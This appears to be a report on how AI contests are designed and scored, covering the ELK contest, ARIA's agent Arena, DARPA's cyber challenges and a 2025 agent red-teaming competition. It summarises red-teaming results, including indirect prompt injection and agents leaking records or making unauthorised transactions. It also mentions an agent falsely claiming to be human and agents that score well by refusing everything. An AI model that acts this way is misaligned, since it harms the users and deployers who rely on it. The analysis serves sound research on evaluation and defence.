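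A funder could partly address this problem by paying in two stages. It might award half the money when judges accept a test and the other half a year later, depending on who had used the test and whether its results had held up. The delay would be hard on small teams, and popularity is an imperfect guide to quality, but the judges would have some evidence that isn't available on the closing date.

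### Writing an argument

The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on the theory of AI alignment, ran the Eliciting Latent Knowledge contest in early 2022. Eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of getting an AI system to tell people what it knows when they can't check the answer.

The center illustrated it with an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The AI predicts what the security cameras will show after each action it might take. If a thief steals the diamond and sticks a photograph of it in front of the camera, the video still looks normal. The AI may have worked out that the diamond is gone, but its prediction of the video doesn't show that.

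One obvious remedy is to train a "reporter", an extra component that answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" Training it requires examples where people already know the answer. On those examples, a reporter that says what the AI knows would do just as well as one that predicts what a person would believe after watching the video. Their answers differ only when the video would fool a person, and people can't supply the right answer in those cases, so training might produce either reporter.

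Entrants proposed methods to ensure they got the honest reporter. The center's researchers then tried to describe a plausible situation in which the method would still produce the wrong reporter. Such a counterexample was enough to reject the proposal as a solution, so the researchers didn't need to train a model. A rejected proposal could still win money for a new idea.

The center had offered prizes of $5,000 to $50,000. According to *ELK prize results* (2022), it received 197 proposals, awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, and gave another 24 entries $1,000 each. It paid $274,000 in total, slightly more than SafeBench. Nobody solved the problem, but the center got a collection of approaches, which it published in groups with the counterexamples that defeated them, and learned which people could do this kind of work.

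Whether that was worth $274,000 depends on what the center would have learned anyway. A record of failed approaches can save later researchers a lot of time, but only if the counterexamples are right. The center both defined the problem and judged the entries, so a proposal that rejected its assumptions may have had a poor chance. An outside judge could reduce this risk, although in 2022 few people knew the problem well enough to judge entries.

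A mathematical proof is easier to judge than an informal argument, since experts can agree on what makes a proof valid. Informal arguments suit an earlier stage, when nobody can yet state the problem precisely enough to ask for a proof. The contest's format also keeps costs down for entrants, who need no computing budget, but it gives the organiser a lot to read. At four hours per proposal, 197 proposals would take one person about 20 working weeks.

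### Live sessions and a small economy

ARIA wants the Arena to combine several of these tasks, with builders, red teams and outsiders who suggest new challenges. Its March 2026 request for proposals includes live challenges and benchmarks that anyone should be able to download and run on their own computer.

A downloadable benchmark is cheap to run and easy for outsiders to repeat. It suits narrow questions, such as whether an agent recognises a forged signature. But entrants run it themselves, so they can practise on it as often as they like.

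A live challenge makes this harder because the other agents can change their behaviour, but it also makes the result depend on who else took part. An agent that loses no secrets in spring and several in summer may have got worse, or it may have met better attackers. ARIA planned to enter its own baseline agent and baseline red team, which should help. If the baseline attackers stay the same between seasons, a change in an agent's results against them probably reflects a change in the agent.

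ARIA also mentions the cheaper alternative of entering agents in security competitions that other people already run. Anthropic has done this with Claude. The funder gets experienced human opponents for comparison and doesn't have to build anything, but it can't choose the tasks.

The Arena's tasks have since become more ambitious. In March, ARIA still planned a stage of simulations between the digital sessions and any robots or sensors. It had already paid for short exploratory projects, including one on a challenge for securing industrial infrastructure. ARIA has since chosen the physical economy of agent-run organisations, and is inviting comments on an initial specification through Discord.

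Andon Labs, one of ARIA's partners, has tried something similar. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) describes a San Francisco shop where Andon Labs gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a credit card and two human employees. An earlier Andon Labs agent ran a vending machine at Anthropic's office. It lost money at first, claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer, and let staff talk it into steep discounts.

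The vending machine shows why a real business can be a good test. Customers tried to persuade the agent to give away its stock without anyone having scripted it, and the agent's accounts showed the losses. A designer who writes every session in advance will miss some of the tactics that people think of when they want a bargain.

But business results are a poor measure of skill when there are few sales. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AI systems invent real businesses and compete to make the most profit. Eight of the businesses on its website had made 11 sales between them, and all eight had lost money:

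| Business | Sales | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Exhibit Volume | 0 | −$18 |
| Shack Atlas | 0 | −$30 |
| Jolly Take | 0 | −$81 |
| Tacky & Bright | 0 | −$95 |
| Translated by Tomorrow | 1 | −$104 |
| Rescheck Desk | 4 | −$134 |
| Santa Picked Up | 4 | −$177 |
| Same Day Funeral Programs | 2 | −$503 |

The four businesses with no customers rank highest by profit because they spent the least. ARIA worries that an agent could get a perfect security record by doing nothing, and here doing nothing also gives the best business performance. More time might fix this if the good businesses start to grow, but a season of the Arena may last only three months.

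A physical business is also expensive to repeat. Luna's shop has a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, or $270,000 in rent per trial. If the shop fails, nobody can rerun the same three years with a different agent to see whether the location caused the failure. The Arena should be cheaper per agent because many will share one building, and its organisers can at least give each one the same starting money. They could also keep the short sessions alongside the economy. When an agent's business collapses, they could recreate the decisive moment in a session to see whether other agents make the same mistake.

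### How quickly does a task go stale?

Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. When Epoch launched the tier in July 2025, the best AI system solved about 5% of its 50 problems. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning that its scores no longer distinguished the best systems from each other.

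The two scores aren't strictly comparable. Epoch's corrections dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, and a system can't get credit for a right answer if the answer key is wrong. But errors can't explain most of the change. If 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to score on, 29 sound ones would remain, and the best system of July 2025 would still have solved only about 9% of them.

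This took 14 months, less time than the whole AI Cyber Challenge took. If a funder had announced a two-year challenge in July 2025 to solve 90% of Tier 4, a general-purpose model would have reached the target ten months before the deadline. The funder might have paid for something that any customer could soon buy.

The AI Cyber Challenge's task set is probably no longer much use for a contest, because the seven systems together missed only nine of the known flaws. It could still be used to check that a new system works, or to measure how cheaply it finds the same flaws.

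Challenges that ask entrants to find failures become outdated because companies replace the models under attack, not because attackers run out of things to try. A weakness in a retired model may not matter any more. An organiser can reuse the same scenarios on new models, as long as developers haven't simply trained them to refuse those particular requests.

In response, ARIA reserves the right to add or retire challenges every quarter. It may also limit the computing power or types of model that entrants can use, which would make an easy task hard again. However, frequent changes conflict with its aim of tracking progress over time.

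Suppose agents score 90%, 80%, 50%, 30% and 20% on five challenges, an average of 54%. ARIA then replaces the two easiest with harder ones. By the next quarter, agents have improved by ten percentage points on each of the three remaining challenges but score only 10% on each new one. The overall average falls to 30%, even though the average on the three remaining challenges rises from 33% to 43%. ARIA should therefore replace only some of its challenges at a time and report progress on the ones it keeps.

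Entrants also need some stability. A team that spends three months preparing for a challenge will be annoyed, and perhaps out of pocket, if ARIA retires the challenge the week before the session. If ARIA gave a full season's notice before retiring a task, it would have to keep a few tasks after they had become too easy, but teams could decide what to build with some confidence that the task would still be there.

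## How do scoring rules shape what gets built?

Entrants build what the scoring rules reward. If a challenge gives points for speed and none for readable code, a team that spends a month making its code readable will probably lose to one that spends the month making its code faster.

Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained the general problem in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), which is about how to pay people who have several tasks. Suppose a school wants its teachers to prepare pupils for exams and make them curious, but it can measure only the exam results. A bonus for results rewards exam practice but not time spent on curiosity, so teachers do more exam practice and less of everything else. Holmström and Milgrom show that the school may do better to pay a flat salary, even though that gives teachers no financial reason to work hard at anything.

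A contest can't pay every entrant the same, but its organiser can try to measure more of what it wants, or pay for unmeasured work separately, for instance with a grant. Unmeasured work also suffers less when the measured work helps with it. For example, a repair system can use an input that crashes a program to locate the flaw, so points for finding flaws may also lead to better repairs.

### What DARPA paid for

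The AI Cyber Challenge rewarded findings for the work they would save a developer, and it also penalised wrong ones for the work they would waste. DARPA's *AFC Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) gives the formula for the final. On each software project, a system scored

accuracy multiplier × (proofs + repairs + verdicts + bundles)

and its total was the sum over all projects.

| Submission | Points | What it had to do |
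|---|---|---|
| Proof of vulnerability | 1 to 2 | Make the program crash again when the organisers ran it |
| Repair | 3 to 6 | Stop every known proof of the flaw without breaking the program |
| Verdict on a security warning | 0.5 to 1 | Say correctly whether the warning was real |
| Bundle | Up to 7, or a loss | Link the findings that concerned the same flaw |

The first three have ranges because a submission's value fell in a straight line from full points at the start to half at the deadline. A repair was worth 6 points at the start, 4.5 halfway through and 3 at the deadline. For a warning, the clock started when the organisers sent it.

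A correct bundle earned half the combined value of its proof and repair, plus up to 3 points for linking them to a warning, for a maximum of ½ × (2 + 6) + 3 = 7 points. Zhang and colleagues give the range as −7 to +7, but under the wording of DARPA's guide a bundle with a wrong link gets no bonus for the warning, so the worst loss should be 4 points. Most actual losses were probably smaller. Seven of the eight incorrect bundles in the final were wrong because the repair had failed, and a failed repair is worth nothing, so each of those bundles lost at most 1 point for its proof.

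The scoring strongly rewarded systems for repairing a flaw and bundling the repair with the proof. A proof alone earned up to 2 points. A proof and a repair together earned 8, and linking them added another 4, so a system that already had a proof could gain 10 more points by repairing the flaw and reporting the two together.

| Source of points, all seven finalists | Points | Share |
|---|---|---|
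| Repairs | 515.7 | 42% |
| Proofs | 358.0 | 29% |
| Bundles | 317.0 | 26% |
| Verdicts on warnings | 36.3 | 3% |

Linking a proof to its repair usually took little extra work, because most repair systems started from the proof. Of the 99 bundles, 91 were correct. Trail of Bits (2025) nevertheless names accurate bundling, which earned it 30% of its points, as the main thing that set it apart from other teams. The bundle rule probably did more to raise the points for a repair that came with a proof than to teach systems to link their findings.

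### The cost of a wrong answer

The accuracy multiplier was 1 − (1 − r)⁴, where r is the share of a system's submissions on a project that were accurate. DARPA's guide gives this formula, which matches the penalties of about 6% at 50% accuracy and 13% at 40% that Zhang and colleagues report.

| Accuracy on a project | Points lost |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.01% |
| 75% | 0.4% |
| 50% | 6% |
| 40% | 13% |
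| 25% | 32% |
| 10% | 66% |

DARPA wanted to keep systems from submitting guess after guess until one worked. Whether the formula discourages this depends on how often the guesses are right. Suppose a system has four correct findings worth 20 points in total, and ten possible repairs that would each earn 5 points if correct. If it submits nothing more, it keeps its 20. If it submits all ten and every one is wrong, its accuracy is 4/14 and its score falls to 14.8. If one is right, its accuracy is 5/14 and its score is 0.829 × 25, or about 20.7.

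A system that gets one repair in ten right therefore scores slightly higher than one that submits nothing. If every guess has the same chance of being right, guessing raises the score on average as long as that chance is above about 9%. A maintainer who had to read nine useless repairs to find a good one might well have preferred no repairs at all.

The penalty disappears on a project where the system has no points to lose. Twenty wrong guesses leave the score at zero, while one right guess among twenty would still earn about 1.1 of its 6 points. DARPA's guide warned that exploiting the scoring algorithm without addressing vulnerabilities would be "against the spirit of the competition", but a system that submits weak repairs because one might work is still trying to address them.

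The penalty could still decide a prize. Theori, a company whose system gave language models unusually free rein, would have finished second without it.

| Team | Before penalties | Penalty | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 393.2 | −0.4 | 392.8 |
| Trail of Bits | 220.0 | −0.6 | 219.4 |
| Theori | 227.0 | −16.3 | 210.7 |
| Fuzzing Brain | 167.2 | −13.5 | 153.7 |
| Shellphish | 136.0 | −0.1 | 135.9 |
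| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.3 | −0.3 | 105.0 |
| Lacrosse | 10.7 | −1.1 | 9.6 |

Theori led Trail of Bits by 7 points before penalties and finished 8.7 behind, which cost it $1.5 million in prize money.

It would be too simple to conclude that guessing lost Theori the money. Only 31.7% of its repairs were accurate, but Zhang and colleagues found that most of the bad ones came in bursts on one or two projects. They suspect that the system was writing many repairs in parallel without properly checking for duplicates. Theori's riskier repairs may also have earned some of the points that put it ahead in the first place, and nobody has published a calculation that separates the two. (Trail of Bits and Theori also both stopped scoring partway through, so their order may say little about which system was better.)

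### How the finalists responded

All seven teams submitted each new proof as soon as they had one. A second proof of the same flaw didn't count as inaccurate, so there was no reason to wait for a better one. Duplicates did lower scores slightly, because DARPA scored only the last proof of each flaw. If a system proved a flaw at the start and accidentally proved it again halfway through, its 2 points became 1.5. Every team therefore wrote software to recognise duplicates.

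Teams were more cautious with repairs because a duplicate repair counted as inaccurate. Four teams calculated the smallest set of repairs that would address all the proofs they had. Shellphish, a university team, waited at least an hour before submitting a repair, in case a later one covered several flaws.

Shellphish had the smallest penalty of any team, but waiting may have lost it more points than it saved. In a 12-hour project, holding back a 6-point repair for an hour would lose 0.25 points. A system with five accurate submissions worth 20 points would lose less than 0.02 points by adding one duplicate repair. The formula penalises occasional mistakes so lightly that a team should have accepted the odd one and worried about large bursts of them.

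The same is true of the security warnings. Team Atlanta and Trail of Bits called a warning real only when it matched a flaw they had proved, and otherwise gave no verdict. Fuzzing Brain also asked a language model, but submitted its opinion only when it judged the warning real. None of the three ever declared a warning false, because it is much harder to show that a flaw doesn't exist than to show that it does by crashing the program. Trail of Bits judged only one of the 13 warnings. 42-b3yond-6ug, which mostly relied on a language model's opinion, judged all 13, got ten right and earned 9.7 points, the most of any team.

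It is sensible for a security tool to decline to answer when it is unsure, but DARPA's scoring rules discouraged this. For a system with four accurate submissions worth 20 points, a right verdict would add at most 1 point and a wrong one would subtract about 0.03, so even a random guess was well worth submitting. If DARPA wanted systems to admit when they didn't know, it needed a larger penalty for wrong verdicts or a small reward for admitting uncertainty.

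#### What earned no points

The scoring formula did not include cost, so teams gained nothing by spending less of their budget. No team used its full allowance, but the systems still cost hundreds of dollars per project to run. As Zhang and colleagues point out, individual developers need a different product that runs cheaply on one machine.

Teams also got no points for using open models, which anyone can download and modify. DARPA paid for access to the leading commercial models, while adapting an open one took money, training data and time, and might not have worked. Two teams adapted open models, but only one used them in the final. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals* (2025) identifies that team as Team Atlanta, which had trained a version of Meta's Llama to analyse C programs. About 94% of spending on models went to Anthropic and OpenAI.

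This choice made sense for the teams but was less useful for volunteers who maintain open-source software and can't pay for commercial models. Zhang and colleagues suggest a separate track for systems that use open models. That would probably work better than a bonus in the main contest, because organisers would have to guess how large a bonus would persuade teams to give up a stronger model.

DARPA recognised that its formula left things out. In the guide, it offered unscored honours for repairs that didn't slow programs down and for systems that used their resources efficiently. It also invited teams to analyse code that had no harness, but gave them neither points nor a separate budget for the work. Zhang and colleagues still list writing harnesses automatically among the problems for future competitions. Holmström and Milgrom's work would lead us to expect roughly this result, because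 $8.5 million depended on other tasks.

### Repairs without proofs

In the AIxCC semifinal, a system could earn points for a repair only if it had found its own proof of the flaw. Trail of Bits' *Our thoughts on AIxCC's competition format* (2024) described this requirement in the draft rules. According to DARPA's *AIxCC Semifinal Competition (ASC) Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2024), the agency released that draft for comment in December 2023 and revised it in March 2024, but kept the requirement for the semifinal.

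Giving systems credit only for repairing flaws they had found themselves hid how good some of them were at repair. For example, suppose two systems each face ten flaws. The first finds eight and repairs half of them, so it gets credit for four repairs. The second can repair nine in ten flaws it is shown but finds only two itself, so it gets credit for two at most. The first system scores at least twice as high, even though it is worse at repair. A developer who already had a good way to find flaws would want the second system.

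In the final, DARPA accepted repairs without a proof. It tested each one against the organisers' proofs and all those that any team had submitted for that flaw. Theori, Fuzzing Brain and Lacrosse responded by building systems that could repair a suspected flaw before anyone had triggered it. All three delayed submitting these repairs. Theori waited at least 45 minutes and first checked how well its other repairs had done, Fuzzing Brain waited until half the time had gone, and Lacrosse waited until 30 minutes before the deadline.

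These three teams also had the three largest accuracy penalties. Unproven repairs may have contributed, but the bursts of duplicates more likely caused most of the penalties.

The change gave credit for some good work that the semifinal would have ignored. In Shadowsocks, a program for getting around internet censorship, the organisers had planted the same mistake in five places within one function. Three systems repaired copies they had no proof for. Two of these systems needed a proof before they could start a repair, but after proving one copy, they recognised the pattern and fixed the others.

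Being good at finding bugs was still an advantage, because a repair without a proof of the bug could earn 6 points, while a proof, a repair and the link between them earned 12. That seems a fair compromise, since a developer can trust a repair more readily after seeing the crash it prevents.

Testing repairs against everybody's proofs also made shallow repairs riskier. Suppose a program crashes whenever a name is longer than 100 characters, and a system's proof uses a name of 150. A repair that rejects only names of 150 characters would stop that proof, but a rival's proof with 151 would still crash the program. Trail of Bits' *Kicking off AIxCC's Finals with Buttercup* (2025) predicted that the rule would push teams to fix the cause of a flaw instead of filtering out one bad input. The rule also let teams hurt one another, because a proof that defeated a rival's repair could lower the rival's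 accuracy as well.

The test still relied on crashes, so a repair could pass without fixing the flaw. Team Atlanta gives the example of wrapping a whole Java program in code that catches every error, which stops the crashes but leaves the flaw in place. DARPA banned tricks like this, and Team Atlanta designed its system to avoid them, but honest mistakes are harder to ban. When Zhang and colleagues gave the flaws from the final to Claude Code, a general programming agent from Anthropic, 53 of its repairs passed every automatic check, but experts judged 20 of those to be wrong.

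### Would doing nothing have come third?

Iannacone and Bridges (2019), in *Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities*, repeat a claim from a competitor's web page that an entry that did nothing would have placed third in the 2016 final of DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge. They treat the claim as a warning about reducing security to a single number.

In that final, seven systems each ran their own copies of the same programs. A system could attack its rivals' copies and replace its own with repaired versions. Price, Zhivich and colleagues (2018), in *House Rules*, explain how they designed the scoring. For each program in each of about 95 rounds, a system earned

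availability × security × evaluation

Availability ranged from 0 to 1 and fell if a repair broke the program or slowed it down. Security was 2 if every attack on the program failed and 1 if any succeeded. Evaluation ranged from 1 to 2 and rose with the number of rivals the system successfully attacked. The score was the product of the three, so the maximum was 1 × 2 × 2 = 4.

A system that did nothing kept its availability and evaluation scores at 1, so it earned 2 points in a round without a successful attack and 1 point otherwise. In *the only winning move*, fuzyll (2017) calculated the same values on the final's actual scale, which was 100 times larger. Doing nothing earned 200 points, or 100 if an attack succeeded, while doing everything right earned 400.

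The qualifying round had not had this weakness.

| Strategy | Qualifying round | Final, against one idle rival |
|---|---|---|
| Attack and repair | 4 | 4 |
| Repair only | 2 | 2 |
| Attack only | 0 | 4 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 2 |

In the qualifying round, the organisers tested every entry against their own attacks and scored it zero if it stopped none of them. They dropped these attacks from the final because they expected the attacks to stop working once teams began replacing their programs. A team's security score then depended on how well its rivals could attack, and rivals broke only 20 of the 82 sets of programs.

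Repairing a program also took it offline for a round, which lost 2 points. A flawless repair saved 1 point in each later round when an attack would otherwise have succeeded, so it was worthwhile only if there were more than two such rounds, and most programs were best left unrepaired.

The claim comes from Shellphish, which later came fifth in the AI Cyber Challenge. The team had expected rivals to break about 70% of the programs, so it repaired everything it could. Repairs took its programs offline so often that it lost around 17,000 points. *Cyber Grand Shellphish* (Team Shellphish, 2017) uses the results to estimate what the team would have scored with other strategies.

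| Shellphish's strategy | Score | Estimated place |
|---|---|---|
| Repair everything (what it did) | 254,452 | 3rd |
| Attack but never repair | 267,065 | 2nd |
| Repair only after attacking | 271,506 | 1st |
| Do nothing | 255,678 | 3rd |

For the idle entry, Shellphish removed all the points it had earned by attacking. It also assumed that once any team had broken a program, the idle entry would lose security points on that program in every later round. This was harsh on the idle entry, since real attacks sometimes miss. But the estimate may also have left out some losses, because some teams may have held back attacks on flaws that every rival had already repaired. Shellphish thinks this was rare, because the winner, ForAllSecure, had repaired only ten programs.

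A more serious problem is that the comparison seems to hold the other teams' scores fixed. Shellphish made 402 successful attacks, about 67 on each rival. If it had stayed idle, those rivals would have kept some of the points it took from them. The idle entry led the fourth-placed team by only 3,919 points, which that team could have made up by keeping the points it lost in about 40 rounds when Shellphish was its only successful attacker. Rivals could also have earned more points by attacking the idle entry's unrepaired programs.

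The measurements were also too imprecise to settle the question. When teams ran identical, unrepaired programs, their average availability differed by up to 1.6 percentage points. On a score of 255,000, that is worth about 4,100 points, more than the lead over fourth place. DARPA's *Top-scoring cyber reasoning system becomes first machine to be invited to participate* (2016) confirms Shellphish's official third place after an extended verification, but no such verification is possible for an entry that never competed.

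So third place is a plausible estimate and shouldn't be quoted as a result. The weakness in the scoring is clear without it. On Shellphish's figures, an idle system would have earned about 95% of the winner's 270,042 points, so the winning team's two years of research accounted for only about 5% of its score.

#### Rules that entrants worked around

Price and colleagues found other behaviour that they hadn't intended. They penalised extra memory and processing time so that teams would fix individual flaws rather than wrap whole programs in general protection. But some of the programs were so small that even a modest repair would have looked like a large increase, so the organisers padded them with an unneeded PDF file and a pointless calculation on it. Teams could remove the padding and use the memory and time they saved for the general protection that the penalty was supposed to discourage.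 Another team added endless loops to its attacks, which could slow down a rival's other programs and reduce their availability as well.

DARPA had kept part of the performance formula secret to make such tricks harder. Teams tried to work it out from practice sessions, and some got it wrong. Most gave up on network filters, a legitimate way to block attacks, partly because they couldn't tell how much a filter would lower their score. Price and colleagues now advise organisers to explain clearly what they measure. DARPA (2025) followed that approach for the AI Cyber Challenge and published the final's scoring guide in March, months before the scored round.

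They also recommend testing a formula on imaginary teams that only attack, only defend or do nothing. An organiser should also vary the rivals' skill in these tests. The idle entry in 2016 did well because the attackers were weaker than Shellphish had expected.

The AI Cyber Challenge passes the simplest version of this test, because a system that submitted nothing would have scored zero. But an entry that called every security warning real without reading it could have earned up to 8 points, because eight of the 13 warnings were real. Team Atlanta got only 6 points from its verdicts, and Lacrosse finished the whole contest with 9.6. If the organisers had sent equal numbers of real and false warnings and deducted a point for each wrong verdict, the entry's expected score would have been about zero.

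## How should a challenge score usefulness and security together?

If a challenge ranks AI agents only by how well they resist attack, an agent that refuses every request comes first, much as idling scored well in the 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge. Ranking them only by the tasks they finish may put first an agent that gives its bank details to anyone who asks.

ARIA proposes to give each agent in the Arena two scores. Utility measures how well the agent completes its tasks, and security measures how well it follows its security policy, the list of things it must not do or disclose. ARIA would plot every agent on one graph, with a score on each axis. It accepts that utility alone might be enough in the long run, since an insecure agent eventually fails its owner, but it thinks people learn more from seeing both scores.

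ARIA also plans to record two secondary measures, what each task costs and how well an agent performs across different challenges. These matter because an average can hide serious weaknesses. For example, an agent that always follows its policy in nine challenges and never does in the tenth has an average security score of 0.9, even though it is unsuitable for the tenth kind of work.

To award its grand prize and name the best agents every quarter, ARIA needs a rule that turns the usefulness and security scores into a ranking, because plotting them on a graph doesn't determine a winner. In March 2026 it still expected to refine the scoring with its partner and the entrants.

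### Four ways to rank

Suppose three agents enter a challenge that scores utility and security from 0 to 1. The refuser does nothing, the careless agent finishes most tasks but often breaks its policy, and the careful agent finishes fewer tasks and rarely breaks it.

| Agent | Utility | Security | Equal weights | 90% weight on security | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuser | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | **0.90** | 0 |
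| Careless | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| Careful | 0.6 | 0.9 | **0.75** | 0.87 | **0.54** |

A weighted sum is the simplest rule. If w is the weight on security, an agent scores

(1 − w) × utility + w × security

The careless agent wins when w is below 37.5%, the careful agent wins from 37.5% to about 86%, and the refuser wins above that. A funder who cares a lot about security could easily choose 90% and end up giving the prize to an agent that does nothing.

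Multiplying the two scores solves this problem, since the refuser always gets zero. It also encourages teams to work on their weaker score. An extra 0.1 of utility would add 0.09 to the careful agent's product, while an extra 0.1 of security would add only 0.06. However, an agent with 0.9 utility and 0.5 security gets the same product as one with 0.5 utility and 0.9 security, and a hospital would probably prefer the second. The organiser could multiply by security twice, which gives the first agent 0.225 and the second 0.405.

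The product also roughly estimates how often an agent finishes its task without breaking its policy, which the organiser can count directly. Suppose the careful agent finishes 60 tasks in 100 sessions and breaks its policy in 10. It has 60 clean successes if all 10 breaches happen in sessions where it fails the task, and 50 if they all happen in sessions where it finishes. The product gives an estimate of 54 in both cases. But under a count of clean successes, an agent that fails and leaks a secret scores the same as one that only fails.

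Another approach is to set a minimum security score and rank the agents that reach it by utility. The careful agent wins if the minimum is 0.8, but at 0.95 only the refuser qualifies, so it wins. The organiser can prevent the refuser from winning by also setting a minimum utility score. No agent would then win, which is the right result if the funder has no use for an agent with a security score below 0.95.

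A minimum security score gives teams little reason to improve security once they have reached it, and luck can decide whether a team near the minimum passes. For example, if the minimum is 95 out of 100 independent sessions, an agent that keeps its policy 93% of the time has about a 29% chance of passing. ARIA says it may run challenges several times to get statistically significant results, which would reduce the effect of luck.

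Finally, the organiser can keep the two scores separate and list every agent that no rival beats. A rival beats an agent if it is at least as good on both scores and better on at least one. All three agents in the example make the list, but a fourth with scores of (0.5, 0.8) would not, because the careful agent is better on both. The refuser is hard to remove because only an agent that has perfect security and also does some work can beat it.

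A list like this complements ARIA's graph, but ARIA couldn't use it alone to award a single grand prize. The best way to choose that winner is probably to set a minimum security score, then rank the agents that meet it by their number of clean successes. The minimum disqualifies agents that leak too often, and the refuser scores zero on the count. ARIA would first need trial sessions to learn what security scores are realistic.

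### What the 2025 red-teaming challenge measured

The 2025 agent red-teaming challenge mostly measured security. It compared models by attack success rate, the share of sessions in which an attacker got the agent to break its rules, so a model that refused everything would have scored perfectly.

The organisers offered $10,000 for examples of over-refusals, harmless requests that an agent wrongly refused. Gray Swan promised $500 to each of the 20 participants who submitted the most, and their examples had to be meaningfully different from one another. Gray Swan (2025) also said that the US AI Safety Institute would help judge over-refusals. The prize was a good way to collect examples, but it couldn't produce a utility score, because participants looked for refusals and submitted only those.

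The 22 models came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Amazon, xAI, Meta, Cohere and Mistral, and some were not yet public. Gray Swan warned that it might disqualify anyone who tried to identify the anonymous models. This was sensible, since participants might otherwise have concentrated on a famous company's models, and three of the developers were also sponsors.

The organisers grouped the forbidden behaviours into four categories. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* gives the average success rates.

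| Category | Example | Direct attacks | Indirect attacks | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality breaches | Disclosing another patient's records | 7.8% | 29.8% | 17.1% |
| Conflicting objectives | Selling insulin at ten times the legal price | 7.0% | None | 7.0% |
| Prohibited content | Writing malicious code or a scam | 4.8% | 15.9% | 8.9% |
| Prohibited actions | Making an unauthorised transaction | 4.2% | 36.8% | 15.9% |
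| All | | 5.7% | 27.1% | 12.7% |

Indirect attacks, which hid instructions in material the agent would read, worked nearly five times as often as direct ones, so the overall attack success rate depends heavily on the mix of the two. The average of 12.7% implies that about a third of sessions were indirect. If half had been, the average for the same agents would have been 16.4%.

These rates are per session, and a session could include several attempts. The agents resisted 96.6% of attempts but only 87.3% of sessions. The organisers also found that every model showed every tested behaviour more than once. An organiser could therefore report the agents' average security as 0.97, 0.87 or 0, depending on whether the score is the share of attempts resisted, sessions resisted or behaviours never triggered.

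The unit used to score security would affect a combined ranking. If ARIA counted attempts, most agents would probably score close to 1 for security, and utility would decide the ranking under an equally weighted sum. If it counted only behaviours that nobody had triggered, every agent in the 2025 challenge would score zero for security, so multiplying security by utility would give them all zero. Counting sessions is a reasonable compromise, as long as the organiser limits an attacker's attempts in each one.

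None of these counts measures how much harm a failure would do. Gray Swan's rules give the example of a homework helper that finishes a pupil's entire assignment. That is much less serious than overcharging for insulin, but each earned one point on the leaderboard. An organiser who wants security scores to reflect danger has to assign breaches different values before the contest starts.

#### The models' results

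Anthropic's Claude models had the lowest attack success rates. The organisers then took attacks that had worked on one model and tried them on the others. OpenAI's o3-mini and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B were among the most vulnerable to these transferred attacks. Models from the same developer tended to have similar weaknesses.

The organisers also compared these results with each model's score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions. This comparison is the closest thing in their results to ARIA's graph of utility against security, although GPQA doesn't measure how well a model works as an agent. More capable models were somewhat harder to break on average, but there were large exceptions. GPT-4.5 was about ten times the size of GPT-4o but not proportionally more secure, and o3-mini and o4-mini differed a lot in security despite having similar abilities. Giving a model more time to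 reason helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly and o3-mini hardly at all. These results suggest that ARIA needs to score security as well as usefulness, because useful agents aren't always secure.

The results for OpenAI's o3 need more caution. The organisers added it late in the contest, when many attackers had weeks of practice, and warn that this may have raised its attack success rate. Suppose attackers succeed in 5% of sessions in each of the first three weeks and 20% in the fourth. A model present all month would average about 9%, while an equally secure model added in the last week would have a rate of 20%.

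Attacks that worked on o3 also tended to work on other models. The organisers noticed the same pattern with more robust models in general, so o3 may have been more secure than its attack success rate suggests. But late entrants may have reused attacks that had already worked on other models, which would produce the same pattern. The organisers could have avoided this problem by comparing o3 only with other models' results from the same days.

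### What did the attackers earn money for?

A security score depends on how good the attackers were and how hard they tried, so the prize rules affect it. Gray Swan divided the $171,800 in prize money as follows.

| What earned money | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A high rank by number of breaks | $86,000 | 50% |
| An equal share for each break | $45,000 | 26% |
| Being first to break a model on all of a wave's behaviours | $25,800 | 15% |
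| Over-refusals | $10,000 | 6% |
| A newcomer's first break | $5,000 | 3% |

A "break" was a successful attack that the judges accepted. Gray Swan also offered the ten people with the most breaks a faster route to job interviews at the company and AISI, and some of them may have valued this more than the money.

These rules encouraged variety. Each person could count a behaviour only once on each model, which limited anyone's total to 44 × 22 = 968 breaks and meant that an attacker who had beaten a weak model had to move on. But because half the money went to whoever had the most breaks, it made sense to attack the easy models first, and some people may never have seriously attacked the hard ones.

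The prize for being first to break a model gave attackers a reason to try the harder ones. The $25,800 total covered 86 prizes of $300 each. Because the prize was the same for every model, an attacker still earned more per hour on an easy one if nobody else broke it first. An organiser could instead start each prize at $100 and raise it every day until somebody wins it, so that the hardest models have the biggest prizes.

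The prize pool came to less than $3 per successful attack. A thief who could make an agent transfer £10,000 would have a much better reason to keep trying. Suppose a skilled attacker wants £50 an hour and needs 40 hours to find a way past an agent. A £500 reward won't attract this person, so the agent will look secure, but a £5,000 reward will, and the same agent will fail. Reporting the reward at which somebody first succeeded would be more informative, although it would only roughly indicate the cost of an attack, because many people attack agents for fun or a reputation.

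ARIA plans to let red teams concentrate on making other agents break their policies, without having to complete any task, but this may make the attackers easy to recognise. If a red team never buys or sells anything, an agent could learn to cooperate with ordinary entrants and refuse to deal with anyone who behaves like a red team. It would then score well on both utility and security without having learnt to resist an attacker who is also a real customer.

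ARIA could address this by requiring red teams to make some genuine trades. It would also have to choose carefully which sessions count towards utility, because an agent whose task is to buy a part for less than £100 can't succeed if the only seller is a red team that refuses to sell.

### How can results stay comparable?

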